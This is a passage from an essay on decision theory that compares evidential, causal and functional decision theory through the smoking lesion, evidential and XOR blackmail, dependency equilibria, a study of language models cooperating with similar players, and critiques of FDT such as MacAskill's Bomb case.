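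In mechanical blackmail, an agent who follows evidential decision theory still pays, as she would under CDT. A tendency to refuse is evidence that blackmailers will leave her alone, but she has already read the letter, so she knows that this blackmailer has targeted her.

EDT also assigns no value to refusing if the blackmailer never makes mistakes, because nobody then gets the letter and refuses, and a conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero. Assuming a small chance of error avoids this problem, but Soares and Fallenstein show that it can distort the comparison. They imagine an agent that is almost certain to choose the worse of two acts, and would choose the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it chooses the better act, it has probably been damaged and should pay a large sum to have itself reset, so the better act can look worse.

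### The smoking lesion

The standard objection to EDT is Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem (1980), in which a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, 99 per cent of people with the lesion get fatal lung cancer, compared with 1 per cent of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. She can't tell whether she has the lesion.

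Suppose that 90 per cent of smokers have the lesion and 10 per cent of non-smokers do. Her chance of cancer is then 89.2 per cent given that she smokes and 10.8 per cent given that she doesn't. Under EDT, smoking is worth $1,000 + 0.108 × $1,000,000 = $109,000 and abstaining is worth $892,000, so abstaining seems to be the rational choice. Under CDT, the rational choice is to smoke, because smoking is worth $1,000 more whether or not she has the lesion.

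The usual reply is the "tickle defence", which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. The lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke, and the agent can notice whether she has this urge. Once she knows, her choice gives her no further information about the lesion. If 90 per cent of people with her urge have the lesion, whether or not they smoke, smoking is worth $109,000 and abstaining $108,000. EDT then recommends smoking, as CDT does.

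This works if the lesion affects her choice only through feelings, beliefs and wants that she knows about, but not if it influences her without her noticing or if she can't tell how strong her urge is. In those cases, with these stakes, EDT still tells her to abstain if smoking raises her probability of having the lesion by more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

The defence can also change EDT's answer in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it produces a version of EDT that smokes but takes both boxes. Richard Jeffrey's ratification procedure, which asks whether an act would still look best once the agent had decided on it, has the same effect. If the agent's beliefs and wants fully explain the correlation between her choice and the prediction, and she knows what they are, she learns nothing more about the closed box from her choice. If Lewis is right that Newcomb's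 problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma are the same problem, she should then defect against her twin as well.

An evidentialist who wants to smoke and also cooperate has to explain why the tickle defence applies to the lesion but not to the twin. One explanation is that an agent can know all her beliefs and wants without yet knowing what she will conclude from them. Her exact copy will reach the same conclusion, so her choice is still evidence of the copy's. The lesion has no such connection to her reasoning once she has taken her urge to smoke into account. Arif Ahmed takes roughly this view, accepting a form of the defence in medical cases while still taking one box. The explanation is a good one for exact copies and for predictors who model the agent closely, but it is less convincing for a predictor who relies on her age and education, because she could take those into account just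 as she does her urge.

### Paying for good news

Soares and Fallenstein designed a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help. An AI system that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts perfectly, from the system's source code, whether it would pay him $100 million on receiving a certain message. He sends the message if there is no scandal and the system would pay, or if there is a scandal and the system would refuse. The message explains all this and asks for the money, without revealing which of the two is true.

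Suppose the system follows EDT and receives the message. Given that it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. Given that it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal and the researcher isn't threatening to cause one. Soares and Fallenstein call this "evidential blackmail".

| | Probability | Loss of a system that would pay | Loss of a system that would refuse |
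|---|---|---|---|
| No scandal | 99.6% | $100 million (gets the message and pays) | $0 (gets no message) |
| Scandal | 0.4% | $150 million (gets no message) | $150 million (gets the message and refuses) |
| Average | | $100.2 million | $0.6 million |

Both kinds of system have the same number of scandals. A system that pays also gives away $100 million almost every time there is no scandal, which costs it $99.6 million on average. A system that follows CDT refuses, because it holds the probability of a scandal fixed and calculates that paying would add $100 million to its losses.

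The tickle defence fails here because the link between paying and the scandal comes from the researcher's rule for sending the message, not from any hidden motive. Once the system has the message, it can infer from its choice whether there is a scandal, however well it knows its own beliefs and desires.

The example depends on very accurate prediction. If the researcher is right 99 per cent of the time about both kinds of system, most refusers who receive the message get it by mistake, when there is no scandal. A system that receives the message and refuses then has only about a 28 per cent chance of a scandal. It expects to lose about $43 million by refusing and $100 million by paying, so EDT recommends refusing. EDT recommends paying only if the researcher is right more than about 99.8 per cent of the time.

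A better-known case with the same structure, XOR blackmail, requires much less accuracy from the predictor because the demand is small compared with the bad news. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She receives a letter asking for $1,000 from an honest predictor, who sends it only if she has termites or will pay, but not both (an "exclusive or", or XOR).

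Suppose she originally thought there was a 1 per cent chance of termites, and the predictor is right only 55 per cent of the time. After reading the letter, she expects to lose about $12,200 given that she refuses and $9,200 given that she pays. EDT therefore recommends paying, and someone who would pay loses $549 more on average than someone who would refuse. This result is more worrying for EDT because a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss can make money from people who follow EDT.

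Evidentialists can reply that the critics compare the wrong people. Among those who receive the perfect researcher's message, payers lose $100 million and refusers lose $150 million, so the "why aren't you rich?" argument supports paying. Refusers do better only if one also counts cases where no message arrives. Evidentialists can also say that it is reasonable to choose differently after learning something new, as Ahmed does when he defends taking one box against Neal's argument.

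But it would be odd for an evidentialist to rely on this reply. Payers do better among recipients only because the researcher writes to them when there is no scandal. Causal theorists give much the same explanation of why one-boxers are rich. An EDT system would also spend up to $99.6 million to bind itself to refuse before the researcher makes his prediction, yet choose to pay after the message arrives. CDT has a similar problem with ordinary threats, so neither theory protects an agent from everyone who can predict her.

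### Equilibria with dependent choices

EDT is a rule for a single agent's choices, but in a game the other players are choosing too. In a Nash equilibrium, each player compares her acts while holding the others' choices fixed. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) proposes an equilibrium for players who believe that their choices depend on each other. Spohn had the idea 24 years earlier but set it aside because he doubted that it made sense.

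Let *p* be a probability distribution over the pairs of acts that two players, Ann and Bob, might perform. The distribution can make some pairs, such as both cooperating, more likely than they would be if the choices were independent. It is a dependency equilibrium if, for every act *a* that Ann might perform and every alternative *a*′,

$$\sum_b p(b \mid a)\,u(a,b)\ \ge\ \sum_b p(b \mid a')\,u(a',b)$$

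and the same is true for Bob. Here *b* stands for Bob's acts and *u* for Ann's utility. Each side is the expected utility of an act given that Ann performs it, which is how EDT evaluates acts. In a Nash equilibrium, the probabilities of Bob's acts would be the same on both sides.

Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* gives a family of such equilibria for the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1. In each equilibrium, Ann and Bob have the same probability *x* of cooperating. The probability that both cooperate is *x*(1 + *x*)/2, the probability that both defect is (1 − *x*)(2 − *x*)/2, and each of the two outcomes in which only one cooperates has probability *x*(1 − *x*)/2.

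Given that Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability (1 + *x*)/2, which is the probability that both cooperate divided by *x*. Cooperating is therefore worth 2 × (1 + *x*)/2 = 1 + *x* to her. Given that she defects, he cooperates with probability *x*/2, so defecting is worth 3 × *x*/2 + (1 − *x*/2), which is also 1 + *x*. She has no reason to prefer either act, and neither does Bob.

| *x* | Both cooperate | Exactly one cooperates | Both defect | Expected payoff of either act |
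|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.09 | 0.055 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, both players are certain to cooperate, so the probability that Bob cooperates given that Ann defects is undefined. Spohn therefore takes the limit of distributions in which every outcome has nonzero probability. As *x* approaches 1, this conditional probability approaches 1/2, and the value of defecting approaches 2. Cooperating is also worth 2, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. The same holds for any other sequence of distributions that approaches mutual cooperation, as long as a defector would expect her partner to cooperate at most half the time.

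Spohn proves more generally that a pair of acts is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. In the version of Chicken that he discusses, two cautious drivers get 6 each. They can get at most 5.25 each in a correlated equilibrium that treats them alike, because neither player may be able to gain by departing alone from the shared signal.

Every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so the concept doesn't determine which equilibrium players will reach. Mutual defection remains possible in the prisoner's dilemma, and both choosing Low remains possible in Hi-Lo. Ruling these out requires an added assumption about what the players believe, for example that they are exact copies.

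Spohn argues that Ann's choice and Bob's can depend on each other without a causal loop, because the two choices may have a common cause. Each player acts on her beliefs and desires, and the players' past dealings may have shaped these together. In a later paper, also called *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus give the example of two criminals who have worked together for years before the police put them in separate cells. Neither needs to think that cooperating will make the other cooperate.

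A common cause explains how the choices can be correlated without either causing the other, but it doesn't show that the correlation is a reason to cooperate. Smoking and cancer also have a common cause in the lesion problem, and hardly anyone thinks their correlation is a reason not to smoke. Spohn, who defended taking both boxes for many years, thinks a causal theory can justify cooperating if it also represents how the agent's own state of mind causes her acts. Most causal theorists would still cut the arrow from that state of mind to the act when evaluating the act.

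### Learners that include themselves in their models

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies how an idealized learner could acquire beliefs like those Ann and Bob have about each other. A standard learner of this kind has a set of hypotheses about its surroundings and updates their probabilities as it makes observations. The paper proposes a learner with hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which covers both its surroundings and its own behaviour, so it tries to predict what it will do as well as what it will see.

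Such a learner also updates on its own acts. Suppose it gives some weight to universes in which the other player is a copy of it. When it considers cooperating, it raises the probability of universes in which it cooperates, and in some of those the other player is a copy that cooperates too. So it expects more cooperation from the other player if it cooperates than if it defects, even though no universe in its set contains a causal link between the two acts.

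The learner then has to choose using these conditional predictions, and Meulemans and colleagues adopt EDT for this step. They say they could have used causal interventions instead, but they prefer EDT because it allows new forms of cooperation and because current AI models also estimate conditional probabilities. Their results therefore show what learners will do if they reason evidentially, but don't prove that they should reason that way.

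In one example, two identical learners play the prisoner's dilemma over and over, but each cares only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each starts with probability α that it is, and otherwise assumes that the other player's strategy is an independent draw from the same pool as its own. Let *m* be the probability that a strategy from this pool would have defected in every round so far, against an opponent who did the same. The learners defect until

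$$\alpha > \frac{m}{1+m}$$

and then cooperate for ever. This is the point at which each thinks it more likely than not that the other is a copy.

For example, suppose that 5 per cent of the pool always defects, and that each round of mutual defection rules out half of the other strategies still remaining. After four rounds, *m* is about 0.109. If α is 0.1, the learners defect for four rounds and then cooperate. If α is above 1/2, they cooperate from the start. If it is below about 0.048, they defect for ever, because even a long run of identical moves doesn't make them confident enough that they are copies.

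Meulemans and colleagues justify a high α with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. It takes less information to describe a universe with two identical agents than one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that a learner that gives simpler universes more weight in a standard way will always treat its own behaviour as carrying some information about its surroundings.

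The paper's main theorem for repeated games concerns learners that give some probability to the true universe, including their own behaviour in it. Their predictions become accurate, and they settle into a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each learner does what is best according to its own conditional beliefs. These beliefs must fit what actually happens, but they can be wrong about acts the learner never tries. Mutual cooperation between copies and permanent defection can both be such equilibria.

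Meulemans and colleagues prove that in more general settings, where the learners don't know how the rewards work, almost any behaviour can be an equilibrium with suitable beliefs. A learner might be convinced that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, and never find out otherwise because it never changes. Two such learners could keep defecting against each other even if they were exact copies.

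### Telling language models how similar they are

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models cooperate more with players they believe to be similar. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which they were told how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. Each model answered ten times at each level.

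When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. When they gave a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 per cent, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

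Kundu and colleagues also had another model check the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. The models nearly always considered their own payoff and rarely mentioned the total for both players. As the score rose, they more often used Hofstadter's argument that similar reasoners will reach the same answer, which appeared in up to 96 per cent of cases. This suggests that they cooperated because they thought it would raise their own payoff, though a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its choice.

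To describe this behaviour, the paper introduces a similarity equilibrium, in which two players use the same strategy and neither expects to gain by switching. Each assumes that if she switches, the other player will switch too with probability *b* and otherwise stay put. If both are cooperating, a player who switches to defecting expects *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3 = 3 − 2*b*, compared with 2 for staying. If both are defecting, a player who switches to cooperating expects 2*b*, compared with 1 for staying. When *b* is above 1/2, the first switch lowers her expected payoff and the second raises it, so mutual cooperation is the only such equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues also prove that exact copies (*b* = 1) must choose the best strategy they could share, which in Hi-Lo is High.

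In a real encounter, the score would need a source, so Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that it came from a particular test, such as one on moral dilemmas or expert knowledge. The choice of test made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored such scores, but when the score was 100 per cent, one still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and the other 67 per cent.

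Finally, the researchers measured how similarly the models answered some of these tests and gave them the real similarity scores. On a scale where mutual defection earns 1 and mutual cooperation earns 2, the models averaged 1.73 with scores from the moral test but only 1.02 with scores from the expert-knowledge test, where their answers differed more. When the models instead read each other's answers and explanations on the expert-knowledge test, they rated each other as much more alike and averaged 1.62.

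The study shows that many models cooperate when told that the other player is similar, but it doesn't show that they follow EDT correctly. EDT recommends cooperating only if the agent's choice is good evidence of the other player's, and matching coin tosses are no evidence that it is.

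## Does functional decision theory solve all three problems?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an agent who follows CDT ignores too many of the correlations between her choice and the rest of the world, and that one who follows EDT acts on too many. Functional decision theory (FDT) is their attempt to keep the right ones. An agent who follows FDT chooses the output of her decision procedure that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output. Her copy's choice and a good predictor's forecast depend on it, but whether she has termites or cancer doesn't.

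### Choosing an output

Two calculators on opposite sides of the world each add 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, yet anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure the other shows it too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this connection subjunctive dependence, because both calculators' behaviour depends on the output of the same function. A predictor with an accurate model of an agent is connected to her in the same way. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence, as when a clerk writes down whatever a calculator shows.

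Correlation alone isn't enough for FDT to treat one thing as depending on another. Both calculators may be pink, but if one were green, the other would still be pink. Similarly, the smoking lesion causes cancer without modelling what the agent will decide, so FDT recommends smoking.

To apply FDT, the agent needs a graph with a node for the output of her own decision function and arrows to everything that depends on it. She then chooses as follows:

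$$\text{FDT:}\quad \underset{a \in A}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid do\left(\text{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a\right)\right)$$

The underlined expression is a variable in her model that stands for the output of FDT, given her probabilities *P*, her graph *G* and her observation *x*. She doesn't need to know its value in advance.

FDT's formula differs from CDT's in two ways. CDT intervenes on the agent's act, whereas FDT intervenes on the output of her decision function, so her copy's act changes along with hers. They also use observations differently. Under CDT, an agent who has read a blackmail letter rules out every outcome in which no letter arrives. Under FDT, she uses the letter to identify the output she is now choosing, which is her response to such a letter, and she still considers outcomes in which it never arrives.

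The idea that a choice is the output of a computation that may run in several places comes from timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010. Functional decision theory's treatment of observations comes from updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in a 2009 post on the forum Less Wrong. For each possible observation, an updateless agent picks the response with the highest expected value according to the beliefs she had before observing anything.

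The forum post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) discusses counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that shows what this involves. An honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid after tails. He tells her that it landed tails. CDT and EDT recommend keeping the $100, since she gains nothing by paying now. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays, as does an agent who follows FDT.

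### Copies, Death and the blackmailer

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an FDT agent's graph has arrows from one shared function to both twins' acts. If the function outputs "cooperate", both twins cooperate and she gets 2, and if it outputs "defect", she gets 1. She therefore cooperates, even if she cares only about her own payoff and knows which twin she is. She defects against a CDT agent, whose choice doesn't depend on her output.

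The same reasoning leads copies to choose High in Hi-Lo, whatever they initially expected of each other. Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss Hi-Lo, but they describe a similar game in which ten people must each decide whether to spend $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. Under CDT, a person votes only if she thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that the other nine will all vote, so nobody votes if they all think the chance is lower. If all ten follow FDT and know it, each expects the others to reason as she does, and they all vote. In Hi-Lo with a stranger, however, an FDT agent still has to estimate how far the stranger's choice depends on the same function as hers.

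Functional decision theory makes Death in Damascus simple. When the agent supposes that her output is "flee", she also supposes that Death predicted it and will be in Aleppo. She will die either way, so she stays and saves the dollar. She would also pay $1 for the random coin that a CDT agent refuses.

In mechanical blackmail, suppose that the letter has already arrived. The agent compares two hypotheticals:

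1. Her output on reading the letter is "pay". The blackmailer foresees this and starts his program, and she loses $1,000.
2. Her output on reading the letter is "refuse". The blackmailer foresees this and leaves her alone, and she loses nothing.

She refuses, although in the second hypothetical she never receives the letter she is holding. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, because they think an agent should allow for the possibility that a different decision would have changed what she observed. She still pays if the blackmailer makes mistakes often enough.

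| Problem | Value of the chosen output | Value of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate: 2 | Defect: 1 |
| Hi-Lo with a copy | High: 2 | Low: 1 |
| Death in Damascus | Stay: $0 | Flee: −$1 |
| Mechanical blackmail | Refuse: $0 | Pay: −$1,000 |

She also pays Parfit's driver in the city, even without having committed herself to paying while in the desert. In XOR blackmail she refuses to pay, because her output affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites.

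FDT answers all three objections to CDT if the agent has the right graph. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* helps explain what each part of the theory does. It classifies theories by the kind of dependence they use and by whether they condition on observations ("updateful") or not ("updateless").

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
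|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An updateless version of CDT leaves the thousand even when it can see the million, but it still defects against a twin. Cooperating with a twin therefore requires a notion of dependence different from CDT's, and refusing to pay after a threat has arrived requires updatelessness. The case for refusing also assumes that the blackmailer responds to the agent's policy, which is a problem if he has committed to ignoring it.

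### What if a function had a different output?

A function has only one output for a given input. If FDT outputs "refuse" on reading the letter, a hypothetical in which it outputs "pay" is logically impossible, like one in which 6288 + 1048 does not equal 7336. To use the formula, the agent has to know what else would be different in that impossible case. The formula takes the graph as given, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general account of how to work out these differences. They call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

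Schwarz has three worries about such suppositions. One is that they may work like those in proofs by contradiction, where a mathematician supposes something false, such as that there is a largest prime, and accepts whatever follows. In that case, anything follows from FDT's suppositions. If FDT recommended taking both boxes, the closed box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars.

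Schwarz also doubts that the agent's beliefs would still obey the laws of probability while she supposes a different output. She would presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that her supposition is false, so she would be certain of some claims without being certain of what follows from them. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected utility maximization from simpler conditions on preferences and beliefs. They think the theorem covers FDT too, but it assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent under supposition.

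Schwarz's remaining worry is how general the supposition is. Theorists understand fairly well what it means to suppose that a particular event had gone differently. But supposing that FDT has a particular output for a problem changes what happens wherever anyone uses FDT on that problem. It's unclear whether FDT's outputs for other problems would stay the same. If they wouldn't, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

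Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably impossible. People are also fairly good at thinking about how others predict them. This is only a partial answer. A mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true can treat both possibilities as open, but an FDT agent may be almost certain that she will refuse and still have to work out what would happen if her output were "pay".

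Schwarz suggests an easier supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act here", which is at least possible, since some agents do choose it. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. But her twin and the predictor's model of her would still use the old one unless she supposes that they change too, and for that she still needs an account of what depends on what.

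They also argue that CDT has a similar problem. In their view, a CDT agent imagines her act changing while her decision function stays the same, which is like imagining a working calculator that shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048. Schwarz denies this. He says that a causal theorist who considers taking one box imagines a situation in which her decision function tells her to take one box, and that this situation is possible.

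*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* makes part of FDT more precise by adding a node for the agent's decision rule, which determines how she responds to each observation. Under FDT, she intervenes on this node and doesn't condition on what she has seen. If she has a twin running the same source code, the intervention can be read physically, as changing what the code does only in her, or logically, as changing what it does everywhere, including in her twin. FDT uses the logical reading.

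The new node also removes a paradox about predictions that the agent can see. Suppose she takes one box only if she sees that the million is missing. A predictor who fills the box when expecting her to take one box, and otherwise leaves it empty, will be wrong either way. The paper avoids this by making predictions depend on the decision rule. For example, the predictor can forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box, whether or not she ever sees one.

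But the graphs don't show how an agent could discover which logical arrows to draw. She could learn the correlations EDT requires by watching similar agents and recording what happens to them, and the causal effects CDT requires by assigning acts to them at random. To use FDT, she would have to know the effects of changing a function's output everywhere, and nobody knows what experiment would reveal those. The paper suggests that updateless EDT, which requires only correlations, is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. The two seem to disagree only in problems that philosophers consider questionable, such as the smoking lesion.

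### A visible bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill argues that FDT gives absurd advice even when its recommendation is clear. In his main example, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it.

A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and would have put the bomb in the left-hand box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted "right" and that the bomb is therefore in the left-hand box. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict her choices again.

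CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb, because if that were the agent's output, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and left the box empty. MacAskill objects that this violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the best one.

Abram Demski, who works on such theories and commented on MacAskill's draft, replies that the policy should be judged over all the cases the set-up produces. An agent whose policy is to take the left-hand box burns to death once in a trillion trillion cases and saves $100 in all the others. On average, her policy is better unless burning to death is worse for her than losing $10²⁶. Demski compares MacAskill's objection to that of a gambler who accepts a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then calls the bet irrational.

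The comparison isn't quite fair, since the gambler can't take back his bet, while the agent can still pay $100 and live. A defender who recommends the left-hand box has to hold that she should follow the best policy even in the one case where she can see that it will kill her. But someone who thinks she should refuse mechanical blackmail even after the letter arrives already accepts this kind of reasoning, and Bomb differs only in having a smaller saving, a worse loss (death) and a much more accurate predictor.

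MacAskill also questions whether choices should be judged by their expected value under earlier beliefs. Suppose somebody thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and learned that she prefers hummus. Avocado had the higher expected value under her earlier beliefs, yet she should obviously eat hummus. Demski replies that a policy can take account of what she learns, and that "eat whichever I turn out to prefer" was the best policy from the start. Updateless agents therefore respond to evidence like everyone else in ordinary cases, but differ when what they observe depends on how somebody expects them to respond.

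*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* offers another defence of FDT, that the agent can't tell whether she is real or the predictor's simulation, so she doesn't know that she will burn. If she is the simulation, choosing the left-hand box keeps the bomb out of it. One reader objected that the predictor could have analysed her brain without simulating her. FDT would then still recommend the left-hand box, but she would have no reason to think she was a simulation.

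The defence also works only if the simulation cares what happens to the real agent. The same condition applied when causal theorists used self-locating doubt to defend taking one box. A reader of MacAskill's essay pointed out that a purely selfish agent should pay even if she might be the simulation.

The same reader noticed that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees no bomb, the real agent can have a policy of going left when there is no bomb and right when there is one. FDT and CDT then both recommend that the real agent go right and pay. The objection works only if the predictor forecasts how the agent will respond to seeing the bomb. In that version, FDT's advice is as extreme as MacAskill claims.

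### Procreation

Schwarz gives an example in which FDT seems to make people's lives worse. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends that he have children. If he followed CDT, he would take his existence for granted, stay childless and be happier.

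The problem arises because an FDT agent who considers acting differently supposes that FDT's output changes for everyone who uses it, not just for her. A reader of Schwarz's post replied that the story is inconsistent, because the father and grandfather must have had the same reason as the son. The first man in the line would have had no such reason and would have stayed childless, so none of the others would exist. But the first man might have had children by mistake, or because he wrongly believed that his own father had faced the choice. Schwarz answered that he meant the connection to be probable, not certain, and that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

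A defender of FDT could judge the policy over all cases, as in Bomb, and count never being born as a loss, which fits the man's own preferences. But this is an odd way to show that FDT agents do better, because the people who supposedly do worse don't exist.

### Which systems run the same function?

FDT requires a distinction between systems that run or model the agent's decision function and systems that are merely correlated with her. MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which systems are which. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one wouldn't. The two calculators compute the same function if the sign marks positive numbers in the foreign country, but different functions if it marks negative ones, and nothing in the machines themselves determines which interpretation is right.

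He thinks the same is true of a predictor's simulation. Many unrelated processes might also be interpreted as running the agent's algorithm, including, by chance, some part of the US economy. Supposing that the algorithm had a different output would then mean supposing that the economy was different, even though the economy has nothing to do with her choice.

Demski agrees that a good account must exclude the economy, but he thinks that anyone who believes minds are computations already needs facts about which computations a system is running. He also suggests that the arrows in the graph might be subjective, like an agent's initial probabilities. The reversed minus signs seem less of a problem, because someone who knows how the foreign calculator works can still infer one display from the other. The economy is a harder case, and Demski doesn't claim to have a solution.

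MacAskill also points out that predictors often rely on other clues. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor could do better than chance by asking people where they come from. She might also look at their past choices, or paint the transparent box in a colour they can't resist. None of these methods involves modelling their decision function, so FDT treats the link between prediction and choice as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this applies to most versions of Newcomb's problem. If so, FDT loses much of its appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

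Demski is willing to accept two-boxing when the predictor uses such weak methods, but he adds that there may be some dependence even here. Suppose a tenth of Scots, including the agent, take both boxes because of a fairy tale they heard as children. If she imagines a different output for herself, perhaps she should imagine it for all of that tenth, though they may be too few to change the forecast. His answer seems reasonable, because converting people to one-boxing makes them richer only if it changes the predictor's forecast, as Sjölander's comparison of theories showed.

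However, FDT then has to distinguish a prediction of someone's choice from a mere correlation with it. If a physical trait makes people take one box and also directly causes money to appear in the closed box, FDT recommends taking both boxes. If instead somebody inspects the trait, infers that its owner will take one box, and puts the money in, FDT presumably recommends taking one. MacAskill finds it implausible that the right choice should suddenly change at some point as the observer becomes less sophisticated.

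Demski replies that every theory of expected utility changes its recommendation when one option's value overtakes another's. This is a good reply if subjunctive dependence comes in degrees. Let *d* be the amount by which changing the output from two boxes to one would raise the probability that the closed box is full. Nobody has yet explained how to calculate *d*, but with the usual payoffs, taking one box is better when *d* is above 0.001. This amount could fall gradually as the observer becomes simpler, but if dependence is all or nothing, a tiny change in the observer could reduce the value of taking one box by nearly $1 million.

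### An evolutionary simulation

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Noah Topper tested whether FDT would spread through a population. His first simulation had 10,000 agents, split equally among FDT agents, agents who always cooperated, and agents who always defected, representing CDT. In each generation, the program paired the agents at random 100 times to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators scored 7 each and two defectors scored 4 each. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the partner 1.

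Before choosing, each agent received a signal of the other's type, which was right 90 per cent of the time. After each generation, the program copied 1 per cent of the agents and removed 1 per cent. Agents who had earned more were more likely to be copied, and those who had earned less were more likely to be removed. The program also changed 0.1 per cent to a random type.

FDT agents cooperated when the signal identified the other player as an FDT agent and defected otherwise. In the first generation, their expected payoff was 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators. FDT agents went on to dominate the population.

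When the signal was right 60 per cent of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. They began to take over when it was right about 65 per cent of the time. An FDT agent who sees an FDT signal gains 3 by cooperating if the other player is also an FDT agent who has seen an FDT signal, because both outputs then change together. Otherwise she loses 3, so she cooperates only if the probability of facing such a player is above one half. Once the unconditional cooperators have died out and half the remaining agents follow FDT, that probability is about 0.51 with a 65 per cent signal and 0.45 with a 60 per cent signal.

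Topper also tried a population in which CDT agents outnumbered FDT agents by about nine to one. FDT still took over eventually, but only with mutation. Without mutation, the ratio stayed about the same. The FDT agents began cooperating with each other only when the two groups were roughly equal. FDT can therefore remain rare for a long time, because FDT agents who seldom meet each other have no chance to benefit from cooperating.

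Another simulation used Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. One box always held 1,000, the other could hold 10,000, and the predictor was right 99 per cent of the time. An agent who would leave the 1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full could expect 9,910, while one who would take both could expect 1,100. FDT spread so quickly that the population after 200 generations was the same even when it started with no FDT agents. When Topper chose the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs.

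The simulations confirm that FDT agents can do well when others can partly read them, but these results can't show that FDT is the correct theory of rational choice. Topper tells the FDT agents how their choices depend on each other, so he doesn't test whether they could work this out themselves. He also leaves out EDT because of its problems and unpopularity, although an EDT agent could cooperate with other EDT agents in the prisoner's dilemma for similar reasons. A simple rule of cooperating with anyone who seems to follow the same rule would do equally well there. Causal theorists already agree that an agent can benefit from being known as a cooperator.

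### Reception among philosophers

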